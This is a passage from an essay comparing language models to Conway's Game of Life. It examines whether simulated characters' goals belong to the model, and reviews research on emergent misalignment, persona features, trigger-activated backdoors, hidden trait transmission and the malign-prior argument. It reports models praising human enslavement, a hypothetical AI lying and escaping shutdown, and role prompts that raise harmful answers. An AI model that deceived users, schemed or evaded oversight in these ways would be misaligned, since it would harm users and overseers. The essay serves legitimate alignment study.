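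At the time, people had to word their prompts carefully to get a model to answer a question. Given a question, GPT-3 might answer it, add more questions of the same kind, or continue as if the question were a line in a story. janus describes a user who got the correct answer only after telling the model to simulate a much smarter version of itself. This worked because GPT-3 was predicting what text would follow the prompt, and a correct answer is more likely to follow in a text about a smart machine.

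Earlier writers on AI safety sorted imagined AIs into agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions truthfully, genies that carry out orders, and tools built for one job. janus thought GPT-3 fitted none of these categories, though it could produce text that looked like the work of any of them. janus calls the model a simulator and the things that appear in its text simulacra, and compares the model to Life's rule and its text to a glider.

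janus uses two students to show the difference between a law and what runs under it. When one gets a test question wrong, we attribute the mistake to the student, even though the laws of physics moved the pen. The other student, subject to the same laws, gets the question right. Similarly, a wrong answer in a rollout shows only that one prompt led to it. Another prompt might do better, and janus lists cases where testers raised a model's scores substantially by rearranging the examples in the prompt. The essay concedes that physics and a trained model differ in how much is built into the law. Life's rule contains no facts about chess or French history, but a model's weights do.

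The word "simulator" misled some readers into thinking that the network must contain a working copy of whoever wrote the text. One objection to this idea uses hashes, short codes that are easy to calculate from a text but practically impossible to reverse. A document may give a hash and then the text it came from. Its author started with the text, but a predictor reading from left to right would have to reverse the hash to get the next words right, so imitating the author's thinking wouldn't help. The essay's defenders replied that it makes hardly any claims about what happens inside the network. In their reading, the text is what evolves, and each application of the model adds one token, which is the only sense of "simulator" that the comparison with Life needs.

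### Characters with any aim

janus calls the essay's main claim about goals the *prediction orthogonality thesis*. According to this thesis, a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any objective, and with any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. janus adds that agents are among the things one can predict.

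The way training scores a model shows why a character's wishes shouldn't bias it. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, the penalty is $-\ln p$. Suppose that in stories like the museum robbery, the thief gets the lock open 30 per cent of the time. A model that gives probability $p$ to her success then has an average penalty of

$$-0.3\ln p - 0.7\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest, at about 0.61, when $p = 0.3$. A model that took the thief's side and set $p$ at 0.9 would pay about 1.64. Training would push it back towards 0.3, just as it would push back a model that favoured the guard.

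The model also has no opportunity to help her during this training, because the story is already written and the model's predictions don't change it. That opportunity comes only later, when a program starts adding the model's own tokens to the text.

Under the thesis, a model's ability limits how skilled its characters can be but sets no minimum. A model that can't find good chess moves can't simulate a grandmaster, but a stronger model must still predict beginners' moves, because their games are in its training data too. An extremely capable predictor should therefore be able to produce an incompetent villain, and greater accuracy would make his mistakes more realistic.

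### From the predictor to the character, and back

Whether a simulated character has a goal depends on how it behaves when its circumstances change. People often argue that nothing a language model writes can have a goal because the model only predicts the next word. This is the same mistake as concluding that a Life pattern can't have a goal because the rule has none. The engineer's network only predicts the next grid, but it still runs a machine that plays to win.

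A user can test the thief in the museum story by moving the guard, replacing the lock with an electronic one, or having her partner quit. If she adapts her plans to each obstacle and they still lead towards the diamond, she passes a version of the test for robustness. The user can test whether she is retargetable by changing one line of the prompt so that she wants to return the diamond instead of stealing it.

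Fiction is poorly suited to these tests, however. A lock may open because the plot requires it, and ambitious villains in stories tend to overlook something and fail. A character's success then reflects the genre more than the character. Chess is better, because a legal move written in a rollout is a real chess move, and an opponent can answer it in ways that the model didn't choose. Computer code is also better, since it either runs or it doesn't. A character that keeps finding good replies to an unhelpful opponent has about as good a claim to be trying to win as the chess machine has. That claim may not hold for long, because a character's aim lasts only as long as the text continues to support it, and the character may not appear in the next scene.

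The opposite mistake is to attribute a simulated character's goals to the model. Suppose a user sets up a story in which engineers are about to shut down an AI, and the model continues it by having the AI lie to them and copy itself to another computer. The user concludes that the model is a schemer. But the same model also wrote the engineers' lines, including their efforts to catch the AI. If the characters' goals belonged to the model, it would want the AI both to escape and to be caught. With a slightly different opening, the same model would produce an AI that tells the engineers everything.

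A transcript can still be evidence about the model, depending on how much the prompt contributed. If the prompt practically dictates a betrayal, the transcript shows little beyond the model's ability to follow a plot. If the same scheming character kept appearing when people asked for recipes, the model would have a dangerous tendency, whether or not it had a goal. Life's rule has tendencies too, since nearly every random field settles into blocks and blinkers, but nobody thinks the rule is trying to make them. Users would have good reason to stop using a model that often produced schemers, without first deciding whether the aims belonged to the model or the character.

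The same distinction applies to friendly behaviour. On janus's account, the helpful assistant that people talk to is also a character, and later training makes the model produce it nearly every time. A polite answer from the assistant is therefore weak evidence that no prompt leads to a rude one. Because the characters' aims aren't the model's own, transcripts of characters are also poor evidence for or against the model having aims of its own.

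### Does the model want to play roles?

A rival to the simulator account is that an agent plays all the characters, like an actor who doesn't care which part he gets. janus quotes the writer Gwern as saying that people who use GPT for long enough begin to see it as an agent that cares only about playing many roles.

janus replies that one could equally call physics an agent that cares only about moving the universe along according to its laws. This description fits whatever happens, as did the one on which Life's rule maximises the exact history it produces. But janus doesn't leave it there, because the claim that something wants to predict text well can also be taken seriously, and then it has consequences. Such an agent should steer stories towards text that is easy to predict. It should also try to improve its own predictions and to stop people from switching it off. janus didn't expect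 any of this from GPT-3, because its training never scored the consequences of its output.

Other kinds of training score a model on what it generates. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces pictures and learns to fool a second network, which learns to tell them from real ones. According to janus, one such network, trained to draw anime characters, always put them in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, so pictures without them are more likely to fool the second network. A text generator trained like this might steer a conversation away from subjects that would reveal it as a machine, and janus would be willing to call it an agent that wants to role-play accurately. So a text generator could plausibly be a role-player, but only if its training rewarded that kind of steering.

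This is a good reason not to expect prediction training to produce a role-player, but it can't guarantee that a given network isn't one. A Life predictor that sees only nine cells can have no hidden behaviour if it gets all 512 arrangements right. A predictor that reads the whole grid, as LifeGPT does, could in principle follow Life's rule except on grids containing one particular 20 by 20 pattern. The chance of that pattern appearing at any given place in a random field is 1 in $2^{400}$, so tests on random fields would almost certainly miss the exception. Training wouldn't encourage such an exception, so there is no reason to suspect one. But a perfect test score wouldn't rule it out, and janus says that the thesis assumes a model that really learned to predict.

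janus later added that Gwern's own view, as it came out in conversation, was subtler, and closer to seeing physics itself as an agent that minimises a quantity called free energy. If so, the two disagree less about what GPT-3 would do than about how widely to use the word "agent".

### Characters with tools

Developers connect language models to software that looks for commands in the rollout, carries them out, and adds the results to the text. A character's plan can then affect things outside the text, such as files, websites and bank accounts. The owner of a deleted file is affected the same way whether the aim behind the deletion belonged to the predictor or to a character.

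Tools can also make a character more robust. If a command fails, the error message goes into the text, and the character can try something else. Similarly, the planner that played the Life game could work from the real grid at each step, even when its model of the grid was faulty. A plan written all at once gets no such feedback, so its mistakes remain, as they did in LifeGPT's rollouts.

Even without tools, a rollout can affect the world if a person acts on it. Someone might ask a predictor for the best way to get a lot of paperclips, receive a program that pursues paperclips without limit, and run it. This could happen even if the predictor had no preference about the outcome.

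### Predicting a dangerous author

A user can also get a hostile character without asking for one. Suppose a researcher types the title of an article on AI safety, dates it 2060, and lets a powerful predictor write the rest. Unlike a Life grid, a prompt doesn't determine what comes next, so the predictor has to allow for different possible authors. An AI might well have written an article dated 2060, and that AI might have aims its readers wouldn't like.

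If the predictor gives this a probability of 10 per cent, about one in ten of its articles should read like the work of such an AI. They wouldn't look sinister, because a hostile author writing for human readers would hide its hostility. A more accurate predictor would reproduce the disguise better, so greater accuracy is no protection. Evan Hubinger and colleagues discuss this problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) and consider, among other responses, choosing prompts that make a human author more likely. For example, the researcher could date the article 2015, but she would then be asking for ideas that people could have had by 2015.

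janus has a more practical objection to asking for finished work from the future. An article presents its conclusions in an order that suits readers, which is rarely the order in which anyone discovers them. A predictor with limited power may do better if the prompt starts off a process of working the problem out, one step at a time.

### Worlds that try to bias a predictor

In 2016, Paul Christiano described a stranger way for a predictor without goals to serve someone's goals. He considered an idealised predictor that tries every possible explanation of its data and gives the simplest ones the most weight. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument at length and uses Life to estimate some of the numbers.

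The predictor works by considering every program that could have printed the data so far. A program $p$ that is $|p|$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-|p|}$, so each extra bit halves it. The total weight of a string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x} 2^{-|p|},$$

and the probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)$ divided by $M(x0) + M(x1)$. This scheme, called the Solomonoff prior, penalises long programs but not slow ones. No computer can calculate it exactly, for the same reason that no general method finds the shortest description of a set of data.

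Xu estimates that Life's rule takes about 6 bytes in a suitable programming language. A starting pattern in an eight by eight square takes 8 more, and an instruction to print the state of one particular cell every so many steps takes 2, so a program that runs a Life world and prints an output takes about 16 bytes. If such a world ran for long enough, Xu argues, intelligent beings might evolve in it, discover that their physics is very simple, and realise that somewhere a universal predictor gives weight to their world. They could work out which cell the program prints, take control of it, and use it to transmit correct predictions about another universe, perhaps ours. Once somebody there relied on the predictor for an important decision, the beings would transmit whatever served their purposes.

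In this story, the program contains Life's rule, a starting state and a way of reading a cell. The beings' plans follow from those, so the program needs no separate instruction to lie. A program that predicts correctly and then starts lying therefore need not be longer than one that simply predicts correctly.

It is harder to see why the beings' world should outweigh a more direct explanation of the data. A program that simulates our universe must also specify where to look in it, such as at one camera in one laboratory, which can take many bits. The beings can guess the place by asking where someone would use such a predictor for something important. In Christiano's original version, quoted in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, they look in particular for places where the predictor's version of the prior gives their own world a lot of weight. Xu guesses that between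 one universe in a million and one in a billion would use a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand would be important enough. By ignoring everything else, the beings gain a factor of between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length.

A weak point in Xu's Life example is the eight-byte starting pattern, because Xu only guesses that some pattern of 64 cells eventually produces intelligent life. Nobody has shown that a Life pattern of any size evolves into anything intelligent. The estimate of 16 bytes depends on Life, but Xu's argument needs only one simple world with suitable inhabitants, which could be a different one.

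The beings would also need enormous computing power to work out how people in other universes use the predictor. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that they would have to understand the prior well enough to control it, with far less computing power than people need to use it. A commenter on the post answered that such gaps are common, because methods of solving the same problem often differ hugely in efficiency. That makes a gap possible here but doesn't show that one exists. Xu admits that the attempt may take too much computing power for some worlds. He also thinks rival worlds might not cancel each other out, because a single simple world could have most of the weight.

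People who have studied the argument still disagree about it. In the title of a 2022 reply listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, Charlie Steiner accepts the bias but adds, "It's not a big deal." Cole Wyeth, who had criticised the argument, gave it some credence in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) but kept many of his reservations. Nobody can build the full predictor, so the argument matters in practice only if some real system resembles it closely enough to have the same weakness. There is no evidence that a language model does.

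David Matolcsi thinks the Solomonoff prior isn't essential to the argument. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, he imagines an AI adviser that hands a planet over to aliens because it thinks it is in a simulation created to influence advisers like itself. It expects that giving in to the aliens is likelier to bring a reward from whoever runs the simulation. Matolcsi's version is easier to follow, but his adviser has beliefs about its own situation and acts on them for a reward, so it is already an agent. In Christiano's version, only the inhabitants of the simulated world have aims, and the predictor merely adds up weights.

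## Where the comparison between Life and a language model fails

Matolcsi's adviser has aims before anyone consults it, whereas Life's rule never has any. The assistants people talk to every day may also be unlike the rule, because their developers start from a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, and then alter its weights in *post-training* so that its rollouts are helpful replies. janus compared Life with base models, and the comparison supports the inferences that a predictor without goals can run characters that have them and that a character's goals need not be the predictor's. But a model's weights differ from Life's rule in size, in what they respond to, in whether they change, in how easily anyone can inspect them, and in how much of their working appears on the record.

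### What the law already contains

In Life, only the number of live neighbours matters, not their arrangement, so the 512-entry table shrinks to 18 one-bit entries, nine possible counts for a live cell and nine for a dead one. None of these entries describes a glider gun or a chess piece, so an engineer who wants a chess machine has to build all of it into the starting grid, whereas someone who wants a chess-playing character from a language model has to supply very little.

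| | The law | What a person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Chess machine of Poundstone's size in Life | 18 bits | About $10^{13}$ cells, one bit each |
| Chess-playing character from a model with 70 billion weights | About $10^{12}$ bits, at 16 per weight | A hundred-word prompt, about 5,000 bits |

A prompt that asks for a grandmaster contains no chess, so whatever chess the character plays comes from the weights.

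The first inference still holds. The thief in the museum either adapts her plan when a guard moves or she doesn't, regardless of where her cunning comes from. The second inference is harder to apply. In Life, a machine that plays to win and one that plays to lose run on the same rule and differ only in what is on their tapes. In a language model, different prompts can produce different characters only because the weights already contain what each character needs, and the same prompt will produce a different character in another model.

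Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that three models can produce. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as *gamer*, *oracle* and *hive*, and collected 1,200 answers per role. For each answer they recorded the network's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes in turning text into a prediction. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which these averages differed most.

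One direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and consultants and reviewers were at the other. The Assistant, the character a trained model plays when nobody asks for another, was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues call this direction the Assistant Axis.

The base version of one model, Gemma, had nearly the same directions as the trained version. But Lu and colleagues found this by running the base model on text that the trained model had written, which weakens the evidence. They avoided this problem in a second test, where they pushed the activations of two base models towards the Assistant end and let them complete phrases such as "My job is to". More of the completions described therapists and consultants, and fewer described a religious calling. So the base models already had the helpful human types from which post-training made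 the Assistant.

Pushing the trained models the other way made them lose the Assistant's identity in different ways. Qwen, told to act as a debugger, gave its name as Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. Gemma rarely claimed to be human and more often presented itself as invented software. Nothing in Life corresponds to this. An engineer can't adjust the 18 entries to make the chess machine play more boldly, because changing an entry that the machine uses would almost certainly break it.

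### A law that responds to what characters want

A Life cell responds to eight neighbours, whereas the next token in a story can depend on who is speaking, what she wants and what she said forty pages earlier. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's assistants. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing that story well requires some representation of what both of them want.

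Unlike Life's rule, a base model represents outcomes, though it doesn't select for them. It represents David getting the job, but the penalty for a wrong prediction is the same whether he gets it or not. That equal penalty is enough to keep David's ambition separate from the model's tendencies. Because the network represents outcomes, it can already work out how someone with a given aim would act, which Life's rule cannot do. Marks and colleagues expect later training to reuse this ability, because that is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch.

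Sensitivity also makes characters unstable. Lu and colleagues had other AI models pose as users and hold conversations of up to 15 turns with each of their three models. The Assistant stayed near its usual position when the subject was code or editing, and drifted away from it when a user was in emotional distress or pressed it about its own nature. The wording of the user's latest message accounted for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The character's position therefore depends more on the user's latest message than on its previous position.

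A stray cell beside a machine in Life usually leaves debris, whereas a message that dislodges a language model's Assistant character can leave another character that works perfectly well. When prompts told the models to play someone likely to go along with harmful requests, between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of their answers were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent without the role. However, a character's distance from the Assistant doesn't show how malicious it is. *Angel* and *demon* are about equally far from the Assistant, but only *demon* led to many harmful answers.

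Lu and colleagues then tried to hold the character in place from outside. Let $h$ be the activations at some layer of the network, $v$ the direction towards the Assistant, and $\tau$ a typical value of $h$ along that direction. At each token they replaced

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

The formula changes nothing if the activations lie far enough towards the Assistant, because the minimum is then zero; otherwise it moves them back to $\tau$. This cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering the models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. An eater restores its own shape after a collision, whereas the Assistant needed this clamp on its activations. Whatever aims the Assistant has are less robust than the chess machine's, as long as nothing strikes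 the machine's gliders.

### Training as evidence about a character

Because GPT-3's training did not score the consequences of what it wrote, janus did not expect it to have aims of its own. That reason does not apply after post-training, which does score consequences. In reinforcement learning, a model writes whole replies, a person or a program scores them, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Life's rule, by contrast, never changes in response to what happens on the grid.

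Marks and colleagues think that an amended form of the simulator account survives post-training. In their *persona selection model*, prediction training gives a network a set of characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each post-training example works as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

Suppose that, before training, the odds are 1 to 1,000 that a malicious author and not a careful one writes the Assistant's lines. Suppose also that the malicious author would slip a security hole into half of all requested programs, and the careful author into one in a hundred. After $n$ examples of faulty code, the odds of malice are

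$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.01}\right)^{n},$$

which comes to 1 to 20 after one example, 2.5 to 1 after two and 125 to 1 after three. If the user asked for faulty code, perhaps to teach a class about security, both authors would supply it. The fraction in brackets is then about 1 and the odds stay where they were.

An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o fits this prediction. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained the model on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no comment. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. Some of these answers said that AIs should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.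 It didn't appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it.

Taken literally, the arithmetic above predicts that 6,000 examples would make the Assistant malicious nearly always, rather than one time in five. A third possible author, who is careless but not malicious, would also account for the faulty code and could take up most of the probability. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat training as only updating on evidence.

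The effect doesn't depend on post-training. Betley and colleagues also trained a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code. It answered every question by writing code, so they put the questions inside a small web application. The base model then gave misaligned answers more often than its post-trained counterpart. The researchers advise caution about the exact rates, because a program that displays an invitation to join a cult counts as both bad code and a bad answer.

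### Where the malicious character comes from

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied what changes inside GPT-4o when it is trained on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's activations down into 2.1 million separate features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the training, then strengthened each one in the original model to see what it did.

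The "toxic persona" feature has the most control over misalignment. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a reasoning model, o3-mini, when Wang and colleagues rewarded it for wrong answers. Since a score conveys much less than a written example, they take this result to suggest that the broad misbehaviour was "easy to specify" because the network already had a representation of it. Undoing the damage also took little data, since about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated GPT-4o's malicious answers.

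Other work supports the same conclusion. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used the same method on four models with public weights. By strengthening single features, they got previously well-behaved models to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activations on a test question before the narrow training help to predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards.

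Experiments with *persona vectors* bear most directly on whether a trait belongs to the character or to the weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to make one. A program collects the model's activations on answers that show a trait and on answers that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

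A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait in later answers and a negative one weakens it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used this method to adjust traits such as evil and flattery. Marks and colleagues describe the results as showing that prompt instructions and weight changes both shift the same vector. In Life, by contrast, an engineer can change a pattern's aim only by changing the pattern itself.

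Experiments so far have found traits in both the weights and the character. The weights determine which characters the model can produce and which one appears by default, while the preceding text determines which one is speaking now. If an engineer swapped GPT-4o for its misaligned version halfway through a conversation, the transcript up to that point would be the same, but the Assistant would be more likely to recommend a crime in its next reply. The second inference therefore needs amending for assistants, because the default character's habits are properties of the weights.

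### How far the misalignment results go

Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence about a model's aims than its name suggests, because traits aren't aims. Betley and colleagues describe it as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" behaviour. A model that praises the enslavement of humans in one conversation and gives dangerous medical advice in the next isn't working towards either. To find an aim, an experimenter would have to put obstacles in the model's way and see whether it got round them, as with the thief and the guard, but most of the test questions ask only for opinions or advice.

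Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, and more strongly in larger ones. Stopping the training early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90 per cent of the intended skill. Betley and colleagues concluded from runs on a smaller model that early stopping would not be a simple fix. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested 8 models and 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. If so, a single toxic character can't explain every case. Wang and colleagues had already found that different kinds of bad advice activate different features, several of them connected with sarcasm.

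If the characters a language model can play come from its training text, developers could try to improve that text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models trained on different mixtures of text, one with extra examples of well-behaved AI and one with discussions of AI filtered out. These two misbehaved least at first, but all four became misaligned after narrow training on each of three sets of bad advice. Better training text seems to improve a model's default character without making that character hard to replace.

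### Preferences outside the Assistant's lines

Everything so far fits a law that runs one character unusually often, but a test by Marks and colleagues is harder to reconcile with that. They wrote the start of a user's message that offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the task is a harmless probability problem, and if it lands tails, the task is to write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the user reports the result, and the model has to continue it.

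The user writes the next word, and the coin is presumably fair, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. Marks and colleagues repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks that the assistant had been found to favour or avoid, switching which side of the coin stood for which task. The trained model consistently favoured the outcome the assistant would prefer, while its base model stayed near 50 per cent.

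Training on prediction alone would correct this bias, just as it would correct a model that took the thief's side. Counting only heads and tails, the trained model gives heads a probability of 0.989. Its average penalty on a fair coin would be

$$-\tfrac12\ln 0.989 - \tfrac12\ln 0.011 \approx 2.25,$$

compared with 0.69 for an even guess. The Life rule could never behave like this, because it would have to apply differently to a cell if the chess machine stood to gain.

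Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network itself may have developed preferences that mirror the Assistant's. It may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, so that the user now sounds a little like the Assistant too. A simpler possible explanation for the water-supply example is that training made any text leading towards dangerous instructions less likely, whoever is speaking. The same model always changed the subject when asked to continue a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, although the list wasn't a conversation.

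These explanations make different predictions about coin tosses that matter to the Assistant but involve no harm, such as a toss that decides between an interesting task and a dull one. If the bias persisted there, a filter on dangerous text couldn't be the whole explanation. Writing a character with opposite tastes into the prompt would then help to show whether the bias came from leaking traits or from preferences in the network.

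*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gives a different reason to look for a model's goals in its weights. In its experiment, people and models chose their own goals while learning a task, and their choices differed. Telling the models to act as human participants had little effect, apart from some changes in Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model's choice of goals depended entirely on the character in the prompt, a new character should have changed the choices. But the models may be bad at imitating how people choose, and the prediction orthogonality thesis already allows for limits on how well a model can play a character.

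### Reading a network for goals

Anyone can read the 18 entries of Life's rule and see that none refers to an outcome. Nobody can do that with 70 billion weights, so we need experiments to find out whether a network is goal-free. Betley and colleagues trained models that resemble the hypothetical network that broke Life's rule only on grids containing one particular pattern. Their models gave misaligned answers only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the user's message.

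Examining a model's activations can reveal problems that don't show in its behaviour. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. GPT-4o began to give malicious answers when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 per cent, when behavioural tests still found nothing. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other ways.

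Wang and colleagues, however, already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for. When they ranked features without using questions designed to provoke that misbehaviour, the toxic persona and three sarcastic features were still among the top 100. But to find out which of those features cause harm, they had to strengthen them and check for the harm they had in mind, so a feature for an aim that nobody had thought of could stay on the list unnoticed.

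A similar problem affects comparisons of trained models with their base models. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1 per cent of the features in a trained model were new, which supports the view that post-training mostly selects from what the base model already had. They also warn that features left over from prediction training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may overlook the new ones. If post-training gave a network an aim that no character in human writing ever had, current tools would be least suited to detecting it.

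Post-trained models do inherit their representation of emotion from the base model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect emotional content from activations, and they worked as well on base models as on post-trained ones. Post-training had rearranged the representation but not created it. This confirms part of the persona account but is little evidence about goals, since a network can recognise grief in a text without pursuing anything.

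Reading a language model's training data can't replace looking inside the model either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes training GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then having it write sequences of numbers. The researchers threw out every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187, the section of California's penal code on murder. A second model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned, though a reader would find no sign of misalignment in them.

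*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses hidden traits of this kind to test the persona account. If post-training only selects a character that the base model already had, then questioning the base model should reveal a lot about the trained model, and in the strongest version of the account, everything. If a base model detects an intention that the trained model conceals, that supports the weaker claim. The stronger claim would be false if the trained model had even one trait that the base model gave no sign of.

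### What the transcript leaves out

A copy of a Life grid contains everything that will affect its future, including the scores that the chess machine has given to its possible moves. A transcript omits much of what a language model computes, but a standard model calculates its activations from the text and the weights each time it predicts a token, so anyone who has both can calculate them again. Software may store some activations between tokens to save work, but they contain nothing that the text and the weights don't determine.

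The Life grid displays the machine's working, but a language model's text may not. An investigator looking for the inner structure that Fodor demanded can search the chess machine's tape. In a language model, the comparison of moves may exist only in the activations that produce a single word. Characters in novels also have unstated motives, but nothing computes them once the author has finished writing. When a model runs a character, unstated motives can affect what the character does next, and researchers can sometimes alter them directly, as Wang and colleagues did.

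Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, so more of their working is visible. After Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona", whereas the original model's reasoning tended to include reminders that it was ChatGPT. The retrained model didn't mention a persona every time, so reasoning without such a mention wouldn't have shown that the model was unaffected. Marks and colleagues don't know whether a network treats such reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts or merely as calculation that helps produce the Assistant's reply. If it is merely calculation, the reasoning could become unreadable without any change in the Assistant's character.

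### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

Many writers still apply the simulator account to trained assistants. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* describes ChatGPT as GPT playing a character, the Helpful, Harmless and Honest Assistant. If ChatGPT tells someone that it likes them, it isn't lying, because the model is predicting what that character would say. *LLMs roleplay characters* adds that most companies have put little effort into making the Assistant a coherent person. They trained it to be cheerful, truthful and never embarrassing to the company, and left the base model to infer what kind of character would behave that way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) concludes that an Assistant assembled from fragments of many people may also have inherited values that nobody chose.

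Others think the picture no longer fits. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that trained models can recognise when they are producing their own text, while base models can't. It traces this ability to the Assistant character, which makes the Assistant more than one role among many. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that reasoning models outperform larger ones because they do something other than simulate a persona, and that post-training destroys a model's ability to write in any voice but the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues have a counterexample to the second claim. Without the usual conversation format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a computer file and filled in the rest of the file, as a base model might.

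Marks and colleagues set out a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an *operating system*, which runs the Assistant and has no aims. At the other, it is like a *shoggoth*, an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. The most instructive possibility, the *router* view, lies between them. In this view, every reply comes from some ordinary character, but a simple learned mechanism chooses which one.

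They illustrate this with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to use Alice for most questions and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would truthfully say he doesn't know, and Alice would never hear the question. The system would then deceive its users, although neither character would.

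An investigator could find this deception by varying the questions, because the denials would recur whenever the subject came up, however the question was worded. Asking each character about its aims would not reveal it. Varying the questions is the same kind of test as sending gliders at a Life machine along different paths. It doesn't show which part of the system has the aim, or whether "aim" is the right word for a switch, but it does show that a user can have reason to distrust a system even when all its characters are honest.

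Marks and colleagues think that personas explain most of what assistants do, but they are unsure how long this will last. Their main reason for expecting it to last is that post-training changes models rather little. The evidence for this is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire skills that their base models lacked. Companies did much more post-training in 2025 than before, and Marks and colleagues, who work on these systems, didn't notice the persona account becoming less useful, though they didn't measure this.

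Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, starting from random weights and using no human games. They pursue a win, although their training gave them no characters to draw on. The more an assistant's ability comes from this kind of training rather than from predicting human text, the less reason there is to look for its aims in a character.
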